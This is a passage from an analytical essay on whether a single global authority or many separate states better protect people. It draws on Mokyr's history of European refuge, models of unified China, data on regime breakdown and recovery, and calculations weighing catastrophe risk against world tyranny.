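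Better methods of government might not solve the problem. Hanson invented futarchy, a proposed system in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. He expects it to be much more competent than present governments, which could make a world government workable. But in a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he warns that a world futarchy whose goal was to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals. Meanwhile, its culture could drift harmfully and its population shrink comfortably towards extinction.

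In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that past societies competed so much partly because their governments were too weak to manage most of life. This competition limited harmful customs. He expects more competent governments to make some places thrive and others decline faster, depending on their goals, and thinks the differences between them would be useful in the long run. A world state with one set of goals would not have these differences.

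Assadi's evolutionary future is nearly the opposite danger, since there competition takes people somewhere they never chose to go. Hanson's scenario is at least as speculative, and no country has tried to govern itself by futarchy. But the danger he describes does not depend on betting markets. A government can run thousands of honest trials to learn which policies keep its residents content, and still be wrong to care only about contentment. People are more likely to notice such a mistake if they can see others living by different aims, as people under communist governments could when they looked at the West. A world state might allow a province to pursue different aims, but it would have little reason to if it were sure of its own.

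## Divided Europe, unified China and the Roman Empire

Much of the case for separate states rests on the history of Europe. Edward Gibbon, whose *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* began to appear in 1776, wrote that a Roman emperor's enemy had nowhere to flee, because "the empire of the Romans filled the world". In the Europe of his own day, someone who offended a tyrant could cross a border and find "a secure refuge, a new fortune adequate to his merit" and the freedom to complain. Gibbon counted twelve kingdoms, three republics and many smaller states there, and thought fear and shame kept their rulers in check. Kant, who warned against a universal monarchy, argued in 1784 that rivalry between states also made rulers more liberal at home, because a king who stopped his subjects from doing business as they liked would lose power to his neighbours.

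In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005), the economic historian Joel Mokyr quotes these passages and builds on them. He wants to explain why Europeans after about 1500 could overturn ancient authorities such as Aristotle, when most earlier societies had suppressed people who tried.

### How heterodox thinkers survived

Mokyr does not think any European country was unusually tolerant. Even the Netherlands and Britain drove out original thinkers, and Hugo Grotius and Thomas Hobbes took refuge in Paris. But governments were not all intolerant of the same ideas at the same time. To suppress an idea across Europe, rulers would have had to agree which orthodoxy to defend. Catholics and Protestants could not agree on one, and the Catholic powers often quarrelled among themselves.

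In 1723 colleagues of the philosopher Christian Wolff at Halle persuaded the king of Prussia that Wolff's views endangered the realm. The king gave him 48 hours to leave Prussia or be hanged. Wolff found a post in Marburg, in another German state, and in 1740 the next king invited him back. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant sceptic, moved to Rotterdam after the French authorities closed his university. The public hangman in Paris burned one of his books, which publicized it widely. But Bayle's brother died in jail, reputedly because the authorities could not catch Bayle himself.

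Thinkers could also gain leverage without moving. Mokyr's *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (2017) describes how Louis XIV of France and the king of Poland both offered posts to the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani in 1666. The Grand Duke in Florence responded by making Viviani his court mathematician.

Fleeing did not always keep dissidents safe. The authorities in Geneva burned Miguel Servetus in 1553, and those in Rome executed Giordano Bruno in 1600. The logician Petrus Ramus fled Paris repeatedly but was there under a royal promise of protection in 1572, when a mob murdered him in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre.

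Political division would not have been enough without what European scholars called the Republic of Letters, a network of people who wrote to one another across borders, tested one another's claims and credited whoever announced a discovery first. A scholar's reputation therefore depended on readers all over Europe, and a good reputation brought offers from foreign princes. Printers abroad published books that a scholar's own government had banned, and smugglers brought them back. Ideas did best when they circulated over an area much larger than any one ruler controlled. Mokyr draws on the historian Jean Baechler to explain that both conditions mattered because an invention made on one isolated island would never reach the others, while a single empire would have too little competition.

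The Chinese scholar Chu Shun-shui had only one of these advantages, a refuge abroad. He remained loyal to the Ming dynasty after its fall in 1644 and fled to Vietnam, where he spent time in prison, and then to Japan, which twice refused to let him stay. He eventually became an adviser to a Japanese lord and attracted a considerable following. But his work remained unknown in China for two centuries, until later refugees came across it in Japan after 1898.

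### The careers of 1,185 creative people

Mokyr collected biographical data on 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750, nearly all of them European, to measure how much they moved. They moved 3.7 times on average. About 36 per cent died outside the state where they were born if every small German and Italian state counts separately, and 17 per cent if Germany, Italy and Britain each count as one country.

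| Born | Average number of moves | Died in another state, counting small states | Died in another country | Average distance from birthplace to place of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1450–1500 | 4.2 | 45% | 21% | 341 miles |
| 1500–1550 | 4.8 | 50% | 26% | 265 miles |
| 1550–1600 | 3.9 | 46% | 22% | 284 miles |
| 1600–1650 | 3.4 | 24% | 14% | 257 miles |
| 1650–1700 | 3.3 | 32% | 12% | 305 miles |
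| 1700–1750 | 3.6 | 34% | 16% | 384 miles |

Mokyr finds that people moved less over these centuries, even though roads and ships improved. He thinks rulers gradually learned that persecution was useless when its targets could leave. By the eighteenth century fewer people needed to flee. This fits the exit game, in which a credible threat to leave can make leaving unnecessary.

The figures only weakly support this explanation. They do not separate people who fled from people who moved to study, earn a living or marry. Mokyr's other measure of mobility, the average distance between birthplace and place of death, was greatest for the latest group in the sample, although the explanation predicts that it should have been falling by then. The explanation is also hard to refute, because both frequent moves in the sixteenth century and fewer moves in the eighteenth can count as evidence for it.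 Biographical dictionaries mostly list people who succeeded, so they tend to omit those whom a government silenced early. Mokyr calls the results "suggestive rather than conclusive", and he has no comparable sample for China. The individual cases are better evidence than the averages that refuge mattered.

### What unity and division cost

In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) ask why Europe stayed divided while China kept reuniting, and what drawbacks each arrangement had. A single authority ruled China for 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800. Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 by 1300.

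Their model represents a continent as a line with people spread evenly along it. Invaders attack from one or both ends and do the most damage at the frontier and less farther inland. Each ruler taxes the people he governs, chooses where to put his capital and pays for an army. The army's strength falls with the square of the distance from the capital. If the ruler leaves too many people unprotected, they revolt. Otherwise he keeps the revenue he does not spend.

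A severe threat may come from only one end of a continent, as it did in China, where the dangerous invaders were nomads from the northern steppe. If two equal states divide the continent, the one at that end has to hold off the invaders with half the continent's taxes while also guarding against its neighbour. A single empire could pay for the same army in the same place with all the taxes. As the threat grows, the exposed state therefore goes bankrupt long before the empire would.

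Europe faced weaker threats from several directions, such as Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east. An empire has to defend both ends of the line from one capital. If that capital is in the middle, the empire's army marches twice as far to its borders as the army of a state that defends half the line from a central capital, so it loses four times as much strength on the way. Two states therefore cope better if distance weakens armies enough, and before railways it weakened them a great deal. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo estimated that a soldier needed one porter to carry supplies for a march of 18 days and three porters for 31 days.

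Rival states waste money arming against each other even when no invader threatens them. But their armies are already in place when invaders arrive, and may protect more people than an empire's army would. An emperor protects only as many people as he must to prevent a revolt, and low taxes may be a cheaper way to placate some of the others than more soldiers. In peacetime his subjects keep more of their income and raise more children than people in rival states do, but an invasion that gets through does more damage.

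The historical figures fit this pattern. In 1750 European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person, or 27 per cent of the cost of bare subsistence, while China's government collected about 12 grams, or 6 per cent. China's population fell by about 30 million, or roughly a third, between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol invasions. It may have fallen by as much as another quarter when the Mongol dynasty collapsed in the following century. After the fall of Rome, Europe's only continent-wide population collapse was the Black Death. Before 1750, five wars in China and two in Europe each killed more than five million people, although all such estimates are highly speculative.

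Ko and colleagues also used about 2,000 years of records to test whether nomad attacks made China more likely to unify. They estimate that each additional attack per decade raises the probability of unification by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the long run. China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks per decade. In the decade of an attack, the probability of unity falls slightly, perhaps because some attacks brought down the ruling dynasty.

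This is fairly good evidence about why China unified. There is much less evidence that unity made disasters worse, which is the claim that matters more for a global authority. China had both a single ruler and more dangerous neighbours than Europe, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. A China divided into ten kingdoms might have suffered just as badly from the Mongols. Ko and colleagues do provide one useful piece of evidence, which is that the two populations fluctuated about equally before 400, when both regions had empires, and between 400 and 600, when both were divided. The fluctuations diverged only after China had reunited and Europe had not. But the population estimates are 50 to 200 years apart, which is too far apart to show much about a single war.

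### Geography and the fall of Rome

Other explanations of Europe's division are geographic. Jared Diamond argued in 1997 that mountains and ragged coastlines kept Europe divided, while China had fewer such barriers. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested this idea with a model of how states form in Eurasia, based on detailed data about terrain and farmland. In the model, terrain alone was enough to produce a divided Europe and a unified China, but it was not necessary, because differences in farmland, especially a very productive core in northern China, led to the same result. The economic historian Philip Hoffman has objected that China is on average higher than Europe, and that mountains separate its north from its south. This objection is fair against the simple version of Diamond's argument, although the position of mountains probably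 matters more than their average height.

If geography was the main reason European states kept competing, nobody had to design that competition or protect it with a constitution. The founders of a world federation would have to use law to secure the kind of competition that the Alps and slow armies made possible in Europe.

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe later prospered because Rome fell and nobody built another empire like it. Several rulers tried. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian reconquered Italy and North Africa from Constantinople, but within a century attackers on two sides had almost destroyed his empire. Charlemagne ruled much of western Europe, but his successors lost control as Vikings, Magyars and Muslims attacked from different directions. Ko and colleagues admit that their model cannot explain why the number of European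 states kept rising after 1100, when these threats had eased. They suggest that the early division had by then allowed independent cities and a powerful Church to establish themselves, and that both hindered any new emperor.

Even if Scheidel is right, the fall of Rome was a disaster for the people who lived through it, as economies collapsed across Europe. The Industrial Revolution began nearly thirteen centuries after the western empire ended in 476. If a world state broke up, its former subjects could hardly count on benefiting from competition within any period they would care about.

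### War and conquest

States compete partly through war. Mokyr says the division of Europe did enormous harm, and cites the French wars of religion (1562–1598) and the Thirty Years War (1618–1648). Armies destroyed towns and farmland and spread disease. Mokyr thinks Gibbon's description of Europe's wars as "temperate and undecisive contests" is badly wrong about these conflicts. He accepts that fighting may at times have cancelled out whatever Europe gained from having many states.

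War also explains much of the difference in taxes. Most taxes in early modern Europe paid for wars that arose from political and religious division. So rivalry did not keep taxes low, though Brennan and Buchanan's theory might suggest that it would. Britain had one of Europe's most successful economies and some of its heaviest taxes. A ruler may fear that high taxes will drive merchants away, but he will raise them if he fears invasion more.

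The rivalry also harmed people outside Europe. Centuries of fighting gave Europeans better weapons and better-organised armies, which they used to conquer and enslave people on other continents. Historians such as Sven Beckert regard this violence as a main source of Europe's wealth. Mokyr replies that Europeans needed superior technology before they could conquer so widely, and that plunder destroys more wealth than it transfers. He is probably right that plunder cannot explain two centuries of growth. But by his own account, the wars between European states helped make the conquests possible. A comparison of European incomes alone therefore leaves out many of the people this competition harmed.

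Europe recovered from the Thirty Years War, but a war between nuclear powers might leave much less to recover. Europe's history before 1800 shows that the benefits of competition between states could outweigh the harm from their wars when armies fought with muskets. It is a poor guide to whether those benefits justify the risk of war now, and that risk is one of Bostrom's reasons for wanting an authority that can compel states.

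### Whether division led to growth

In many regions, political division did not lead to sustained economic growth. India had many rival states in the eighteenth century, and a British trading company conquered much of it. Competition between states can also end when one state defeats the others. China consisted of competing kingdoms from 475 BC until 221 BC, when one of them, Qin, completed its conquest of the rest.

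The pattern within Europe is also awkward for the theory, because Italy and Germany were the most divided regions but Britain industrialised first. Defenders of the theory can answer that British inventors drew on knowledge from the whole continent. The engineer John Smeaton, for example, travelled to the Low Countries to study their canals and harbours, and taught himself French to read French experts on water flow. This answer is reasonable, but if Europe counts only as a whole, the theory rests on a single case.

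In *A Market for Ideas?*, a largely favourable review of Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth*, Vries (2017) accepts that Europe had a competitive market for new ideas but doubts that this explains its economic growth. Parts of Italy and central Europe took part in the Enlightenment without becoming economic leaders. Modern growth began decades later, and many of the early industrial inventions came from practical craftsmen, many of whom had no connection with enlightened thinking. Vries concludes that the Enlightenment may have been necessary for modern growth but is highly unlikely to have been sufficient.

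Mokyr himself gives craftsmen a large role. He argues that science and craft needed each other, as when the instrument maker James Watt took advice from the chemist Joseph Black while working on the steam engine. Vries agrees, and both think Britain's advantage lay partly in its skilled mechanics. Europe's division into separate states does little to explain why Britain had so many of them.

This dispute matters more for some of the five protections than for others. The case for separate states as places of refuge does not depend on whether Europe's division caused the Industrial Revolution, since Wolff benefited from escaping to Marburg either way. But defending separate states on the grounds that competition makes people rich requires a much stronger link between division and industrialization than historians have found.

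### What carries over to a global authority

Neither Rome nor China ruled the world, despite Gibbon's claim about Rome. Rome had Persia and the Germanic peoples on its borders, and China had the steppe. Their emperors always had outside rivals, and a few of their subjects found somewhere to go, as Chu did. This history, like the modern studies of emigration, therefore includes no case of a government that ruled the whole world.

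Mongol invasions were among China's worst disasters, but a world state would have no outsiders to invade it, so the swings in China's population do not show how dangerous one would be. A world state could still collapse through rebellion or civil war. Ko and colleagues think their argument extends to such shocks, but their model covers only invasions.

A world government might also tax more heavily than the Chinese emperors did. In the model, an emperor cuts taxes to placate people whom his army cannot protect from invaders. A world ruler would face no invaders, so he could disband the army, collect the full tax and keep all of it. The model exaggerates here, because its people revolt only over damage from invaders, whereas real people also revolt over taxes.

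A world state might also last longer than the old empires, which would be good or bad depending on whether its government was decent. Rome and the Carolingian empire struggled partly because their armies lost so much strength over long distances. Aircraft and instant communication have removed much of that difficulty, and a world state would have no outside enemies to stretch its forces.

Mokyr's account of censorship is the part of this history that best applies to a global authority. Europe's rulers failed to suppress new ideas because they could not act together. A global authority with power over speech would not have that problem, and a philosopher expelled for his ideas, as Wolff was, would have nowhere like Marburg to go. An authority that could only ban certain weapons would prevent only the scientists whose research the ban covered from taking their work abroad, which would be one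 of the ban's purposes.

Separate states are also not enough to reproduce Europe's advantage. If governments block foreign books and websites, their countries can suffer all the harms of rivalry while losing much of what they could learn from each other. A world state could keep communication open, perhaps more easily than rival states can, but only for as long as its rulers wished.

Some of the protection thinkers had in Europe came from divisions within states. Universities, towns, guilds and provincial courts often had powers of their own, and a clever scholar could set one authority against another. The alchemist and engineer Johann Becher played the Habsburg emperor in Vienna against the emperor's own treasury. A world state could contain many such bodies, and they might protect people in the same way. But Becher could also leave the empire when he ran out of German patrons, and he ended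 up in England.

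## Many governments or one: how failures spread and how they end

When the king of Prussia turned against Christian Wolff, a university under another ruler took him in. Wolff was lucky that the two governments did not fail at the same time. This is independent failure, the last of the five protections, and a global authority would end it on matters within its mandate. The harm would depend on how often governments fall into misrule, how long they take to recover, and whether other governments speed up the recovery. Nobody knows these rates for a world government, so most of the calculations here are illustrations rather than forecasts.

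### How likely a fall is

In his article for the Cato Institute, Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year. The chance that it stays democratic for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that it becomes a dictatorship in that time is about 63 per cent. Somin mistakenly gives 37 per cent as the chance of dictatorship, which understates his own case.

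The 1 per cent is a guess, but it can be compared with estimates for real countries. Good Authority, a political science website, puts the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States at almost 1 in 25 at its worst in the nineteenth century, and at less than 1 in 3,000 by 2016. The risk in Weimar Germany in 1932 was 78 times the 2016 American figure, or a little under 2.6 per cent. If these risks stayed constant, a government like the American one in 2016 would have about a 3 per cent chance of falling within a century, and one like Weimar Germany about a 93 per cent chance.

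*How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023) finds that low incomes and new institutions explain much of the recent backsliding in young democracies. A world government would start with new institutions and a population much poorer than America's. Somin adds that most of its citizens would have lived in a democracy only briefly, or never. So 1 per cent seems reasonable for its early decades, and probably too high for later ones if it survived and its people grew richer.

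Caplan, writing at Econlib in 2008, gave a 5 per cent probability to a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand years or more. He admits that this is largely guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. But he thinks that uniting the world against exaggerated dangers could create a greater one.

### Falling and recovering

Somin's calculation leaves out recovery, though most dictatorships eventually end. Suppose that each year a decently governed state has a 1 per cent chance of falling into misrule, and a misruled state has a 4 per cent chance of recovering. Good government then lasts 100 years on average and misrule 25, so in the long run the state is misruled for 25 years in every 125, or 20 per cent of the time. In general, if a is the yearly chance of falling and b the yearly chance of recovering, the share of time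 under misrule is a/(a + b).

If the world were divided into ten equal states that fell into misrule and recovered independently, the chance that all ten were under misrule at a given moment would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A single authority with the same rates would put everyone under misrule 20 per cent of the time.

Despite this large difference, the average number of people under misrule is the same. With ten states, two are misruled on average, or 20 per cent of the world's people, and a single authority misrules everyone 20 per cent of the time. But with ten states somebody is usually suffering, because all ten have decent governments at once only 11 per cent of the time, whereas everyone has one 80 per cent of the time under the single authority.

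Anyone who cares only about that average therefore has no reason yet to prefer ten governments. The reason has to come from what a decent government can do for people living under a bad one. It can take some of them in, and it may also help their country to recover. If a single authority still falls at 1 per cent a year but has no rivals to help it recover, the long-run results could look like this:

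| Chance of recovery each year | Average length of misrule | Share of time under misrule |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 years | 20% |
| 2% | 50 years | 33% |
| 1% | 100 years | 50% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 67% |

The alarming result in the last row requires rivals to account for seven eighths of the original recovery rate. If they account for half, the share rises only to 33 per cent. Rivals can also cause falls, by conquering their neighbours or plotting against them. If a world without rivals had half as many falls and recoveries, the share would stay at 20 per cent, but each period of misrule would last twice as long.

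### Failures that come together

Real states do not fail independently. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) records the start and end of more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, defining a regime as the rules that determine who holds power. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1 to 5 per cent of regimes broke down each year. About 20 per cent broke down in 1848, and the annual rate was close to that just after each world war.

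The breakdown of a government does not always lead to misrule. Many of the revolutions of 1848 aimed at freer government, though the results could be brief, as in Modena, Italy, where the provisional government lasted from March to August. Bad government can also spread in this way. Somin notes that fascist and communist movements exploited crises to seize power in Russia, Italy and Germany, all within sixteen years.

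Shared crises make universal misrule much more likely. Suppose the world is in crisis 10 per cent of the time, and each of the ten states has a 65 per cent chance of being misruled during a crisis and a 15 per cent chance otherwise. Each state's average chance of misrule remains 20 per cent, but all ten are now misruled at once about one time in 740, rather than the one in ten million expected if their failures were independent. That is still about 150 times less often than under the single authority. Having many states therefore gives less protection than the simple calculation suggests, but it does protect against universal misrule as long as no state conquers the others.

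### How dictatorships end

The fall of a dictator usually does not lead to democracy. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, examines the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Often someone from the same inner circle took over, as Hosni Mubarak did in Egypt after Anwar Sadat's assassination. When a whole regime collapsed, another autocracy replaced it more than half the time, as in Iran in 1979.

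The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years, but the median unbroken period of autocracy lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on the index of democracy. If the chance of recovery is the same every year, medians of 23 and 28 years imply an annual chance of about 2.5 to 3 per cent. The 4 per cent in the illustration is a little optimistic. Its 20 per cent share of misrule is also a little optimistic, at least if most dictatorships count as misrule, since Geddes, Wright and Frantz estimate in *How Dictatorships Work* that roughly 40 per cent of nations are under dictatorship.

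About a third of autocracies end with a coup and about a quarter with an election, according to *Paths to Power*, a book review in Al Majalla. Neither requires a foreign power. A world state would have generals and might hold elections, so its people would have some chance of recovering from autocracy even without rival states.

Coups, however, seldom bring democracy. Fewer than one in five of the regimes that ended by coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion gave way to a democracy. Democracy followed in nearly three quarters of the cases where rulers lost an election or changed the rules themselves. Geddes and colleagues note that they did not control for other differences, and rulers who leave peacefully may govern countries that were already closer to democracy. Still, the figures suggest that people under a despotic world government would do best if their rulers agreed to leave.

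Dictators have more reason to agree to step down if they can live safely abroad afterwards, so the refuge that protects a tyranny's victims can also shorten the tyranny. In regimes where one man controlled policy and appointments, 69 per cent of leaders suffered exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 per cent in regimes run by a dominant party. Geddes and colleagues think that outsiders who want such a man to step down would probably have to offer him a safe exile. Nobody could make that offer to a world dictator, because wherever he retired he would live under his successors, who could change their minds about leaving him alone.

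Totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life, are a harder case. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says they have typically fallen through war, resistance or failed succession plans. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) asks whether the main ones were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's rule lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat, while the Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. These three cases are too few to settle the question. A world state would face no foreign armies, but its rulers' deaths could still end the regime, unless technology could extend their lives or guarantee the loyalty of their successors.

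### How rivals speed recovery

Foreign armies have ended many regimes besides Hitler's. In the records of Djuve and colleagues, war between states ended more regimes than popular uprisings did, especially in the Napoleonic period and around the end of the Second World War. But conquerors overthrow good governments as well as bad ones. Germany overran several democracies in 1940, which the Allies later freed.

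Foreign overthrow has also become much less likely in the countries where it might matter most. No state is likely to invade a dictatorship with a large nuclear arsenal, so people living under one already have little hope of rescue to lose in a world state.

Somin worries that a tyrannical world government with the only nuclear weapons could destroy a rebellious city without fear of retaliation. He adds that dictators such as Saddam Hussein and Bashar Assad used weapons of mass destruction against their own opponents, and that fear of outside intervention somewhat restrains such rulers. Bostrom mentions that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal as a buffer against any state that tried to rearm. His other suggestion, to dismantle all nuclear weapons under inspection, would be safer for the authority's subjects, though a tyrant might build new ones.

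Rivals can also help by example. Somin thinks the democratic transitions in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire those in Latin America in the 1980s. Democracies tend to appear in clusters. *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization* (Gleditsch and Ward 2006) finds that conditions inside each country cannot adequately explain this pattern, and argues that outside forces change how much power different groups have and what those groups think of their institutions.

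It is difficult to prove that one country's example caused another's transition. Brinks and Coppedge, in *Diffusion is No Illusion*, warn that many studies cannot distinguish real influence between neighbours from similarities in their economies or histories. *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization* combines these explanations by proposing that a shared economic or political shock first brings regimes down, and influence from other countries matters only afterwards. If this is right, the free neighbours of a dictatorship may do less to topple it than to shape what replaces it. That would still be valuable, because one autocracy often follows another.

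The Arab Spring of 2011 shows that unrest can spread more easily than democracy. When Geddes and colleagues wrote in 2014, two thirds of the region's autocracies had survived. Of the four that had ended, only Tunisia's had given way to democracy, and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021.

Aid to a dictator's opponents may also help. Geddes and colleagues suggest that money for peaceful groups may do more for democracy than weapons or an invasion, but they base this on the same uncontrolled comparison between violent and peaceful endings. Foreign governments can also discourage overthrows. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* reports that, since the Cold War, several Western countries have adopted policies of suspending aid after a coup against an elected government.

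### Rivals that prop up dictators

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supported dictators who were useful to them. Geddes and colleagues find evidence of this in their data. Military regimes were most common at the height of the Cold War, and the number of dictatorships run by a dominant party fell by about half when the Cold War ended. Autocracies that collapsed after 1990 were also much more likely to become democracies than those that collapsed earlier.

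Rivals sometimes caused the fall as well. In 1953 a CIA-backed coup removed Mohammad Mosaddeq, Iran's elected prime minister, and the Shah took personal control. Djuve and colleagues treat this as the end of one regime and the start of another, even though the monarchy survived. The Shah ruled until the 1979 revolution, and Iranians have not had a democracy since.

Rival states help speed recovery when the most powerful of them are decent and do not need dictators as allies, but their existence alone is not enough. If the leading powers were tyrannies, a world of many states might recover more slowly than one under a single authority with honest courts and a free press.

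No study has measured how much of the recovery rate comes from other countries. So many autocracies end through coups and elections at home that other countries probably don't usually account for seven eighths of it. Half is a more defensible guess. But if a totalitarian government could watch everyone, recovery from within might be close to impossible, and recovery might depend almost entirely on outside help.

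### When one failure is enough

Misrule mostly harms the people of the country that suffers it. An engineered germ could kill people everywhere, and this reverses the arithmetic.

Suppose that each of 195 states has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of allowing a global catastrophe, because its inspectors overlook a laboratory or its government refuses to inspect any. The chance that every state gets through the year safely is 0.999¹⁹⁵, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 18 per cent in one year and about 86 per cent over ten. To keep the world's yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, each state would have to reduce its own risk to about one in 195,000. Bostrom states in a note the general rule that if many actors can each do something on their own, the chance that at least one of them does it approaches certainty as their number grows.

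Having many states protects people against universal misrule, because every state has to fail before nobody has a decent government. But it also exposes people to more danger from failures that spread between states, because a failure in any one state can harm the rest, and with more states there are more places for such a failure to start.

Correlation lowers the risk here. If all 195 states had their careless years at the same time, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be closer to 0.1 per cent than to 18 per cent.

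The risks would also differ between states. If only ten states had laboratories that could make the germ, the total risk would be about 1 per cent a year, and those ten might be able to control the danger by agreement, as Somin proposes for climate change. The 18 per cent figure fits Bostrom's more frightening case, in which people in any country could make a weapon cheaply.

### Why one authority would not inherit one state's risk

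In Bostrom's case the danger comes mainly from individuals, so replacing 195 governments with one would not by itself cut the risk from 18 per cent to 0.1 per cent. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a population of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, however many governments there were.

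If the authority only took over the existing laboratories and inspectors, the risk would stay at about 18 per cent. To reduce it to 0.1 per cent, the authority would have to be nearly 200 times as good at preventing misuse as the average state was before. It could do some of this by extending the best state's methods to every country, following suspects across borders and inspecting places where governments had refused inspection. But if its standard test failed to detect a certain germ, the test would fail everywhere, although at least one of 195 separate inspectorates would probably have made the same mistake.

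A single authority has a clearer advantage in reducing the dangers that governments themselves create. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that war and military competition between great powers cause much of the risk of human extinction. The Soviet Union, for example, had a programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and the country accidentally released anthrax in 1979. A government with no rivals would have much less reason to run such a programme.

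Jebari and Adler are answering the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that unity would reduce the risk enough. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so by his reasoning a world government would have only about 20 times as much incentive to protect humanity as the American government has now. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit comes from changing how states behave towards one another, not from giving one government a larger population to care about. This is a good reply, but it does not show that a world state is needed, because their "world system of governance" could also be a close union of separate governments, like a larger European Union.

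They also say little about lone attackers. They think terrorism is unlikely to cause destruction on the scale of extinction, which may be true of present weapons but not of the ones Bostrom has in mind. And because their subject is extinction, they don't count a lasting world tyranny as a harm in their argument.

### Weighing misuse against misrule

A rough calculation can show which beliefs matter most. In it, a year under decent government is worth 1, a year under misrule is worth ½, and every year after a catastrophe is worth 0. If a world of many states is under misrule 20 per cent of the time, an average year is worth 0.9 until a catastrophe happens. If a single authority prevented every catastrophe, which is a generous assumption, but had only a 0.5 per cent chance each year of recovering from misrule, it would be under misrule 67 per cent of the time, and an average year would be worth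 0.67.

Over a century, the single authority does better than many states only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe among those states is above about 0.6 per cent, or roughly one in 30,000 for each of the 195 states. If the authority's recovery rate is 2 per cent, the threshold drops to about 0.16 per cent a year. If the rate is 4 per cent, misrule is no more common than it was under many states, and any reduction in the risk of catastrophe makes the authority the better option.

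The thresholds also depend on values. If a year under misrule is worth nothing, the threshold at the slowest recovery rate rises to about 2 per cent. Looking ahead a thousand years instead of a hundred divides the thresholds by about ten, because a catastrophe would destroy more of the future. The calculation also treats misrule of the whole world as ten times as bad as misrule of a tenth of it. Many people would consider it worse than that, since no free country would be left to help, so the risk of catastrophe would have to be higher to justify a single authority to them.

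When mass destruction is easy and the total risk is 18 per cent a year, a single authority does better than many states under all these assumptions. If each state's risk is one in a million a year, the total is about 0.02 per cent, and many states do better over a century unless the single authority would recover from misrule almost as quickly as they would.

Somin argues that the precautionary principle should apply to political risks as much as to environmental ones. He is right, but the principle does not settle whether to create a global authority, because the risk of tyranny is a reason against one and the risk of catastrophe is a reason for one.

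Someone who prefers a single authority must believe that a black ball is likely, that the authority would prevent misuse far better than the states it replaced, and that its subjects could get rid of bad rulers without outside help. A defender of many states can point to the horror of a world dictatorship, but must also explain why no weapon will become cheap enough for one careless country to endanger everyone, or how separate governments would prevent that. The choice would be easier for both if the authority's mandate covered only such weapons, because national governments could still fail separately in everything else.

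## How much would a global enforcement regime take away?

An authority that guarded the world's plutonium could leave most people alone. One that had to stop anybody from brewing a lethal germ at home would have to watch everyone. Both would be enforcement regimes, because each would enforce only a short list of prohibitions, but people would lose far more under the authority that watched them. It is worth comparing three mandates:

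- A materials ban covers substances that are scarce and traceable, such as plutonium. Inspectors visit the places that make or store them.
- Universal monitoring becomes necessary when people could make the weapon from things they already own. The authority watches individuals in every country, or forces their governments to, but it still prohibits very little.
- General government has no list of prohibitions to keep to. The authority can decide any matter, which makes it a world state.

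| Protection | Materials ban | Universal monitoring | General government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuge | Kept, except for people who want the banned material | Mostly lost, because exiles remain under watch wherever they go | Lost, apart from moves between provinces |
| Leverage | Kept | Kept over national governments, absent over whoever does the monitoring | Lost over the world government |
| Competition | Kept | Kept for taxes and services, lost for privacy and policing | Lost, unless the centre lets provinces compete |
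| Learning | Kept outside the banned field | Reduced, because no country can try life without monitoring | Limited to what the centre permits |
| Independent failure | Kept, except that a bad inspectorate fails everywhere | Endangered, because whoever captures the system can use it against any country | Lost |

These scores are judgements, and they assume that the authority keeps to its mandate. The loss depends more on how extensively the authority has to monitor than on how much it forbids. Universal monitoring already brings most of the loss, even if the list of prohibitions is no longer than under a materials ban.

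Suppose a journalist flees from Belarus to Poland. Under a materials ban, she is as safe in Warsaw as she would be now. Under universal monitoring, somebody has a record of everyone she meets there. She may still be fairly safe if only Polish officials can see it, but if an international centre holds it, her safety depends on whether anyone who works there would share it with the Belarusian government.

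### What Bostrom asks for

Bostrom's argument supports policing that can reliably suppress actions a very large majority strongly condemns, not general government. Between states, it supports the power to prevent great-power wars, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, control potential "black balls" (technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them) and deal with the very worst commons problems. The authority would not need the power to make states "cooperate on a host of other issues". Schools and pensions could stay as they are, and a policy like the global minimum tax would fall well outside its mandate.

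However, Bostrom limits the authority's aims much more tightly than its methods. His hypothesis doesn't require it to act by fully legitimate means. A single superpower would suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He is describing the minimum that would work, and he doesn't say he would welcome it. But people in the other countries could neither leave the scheme nor vote on it.

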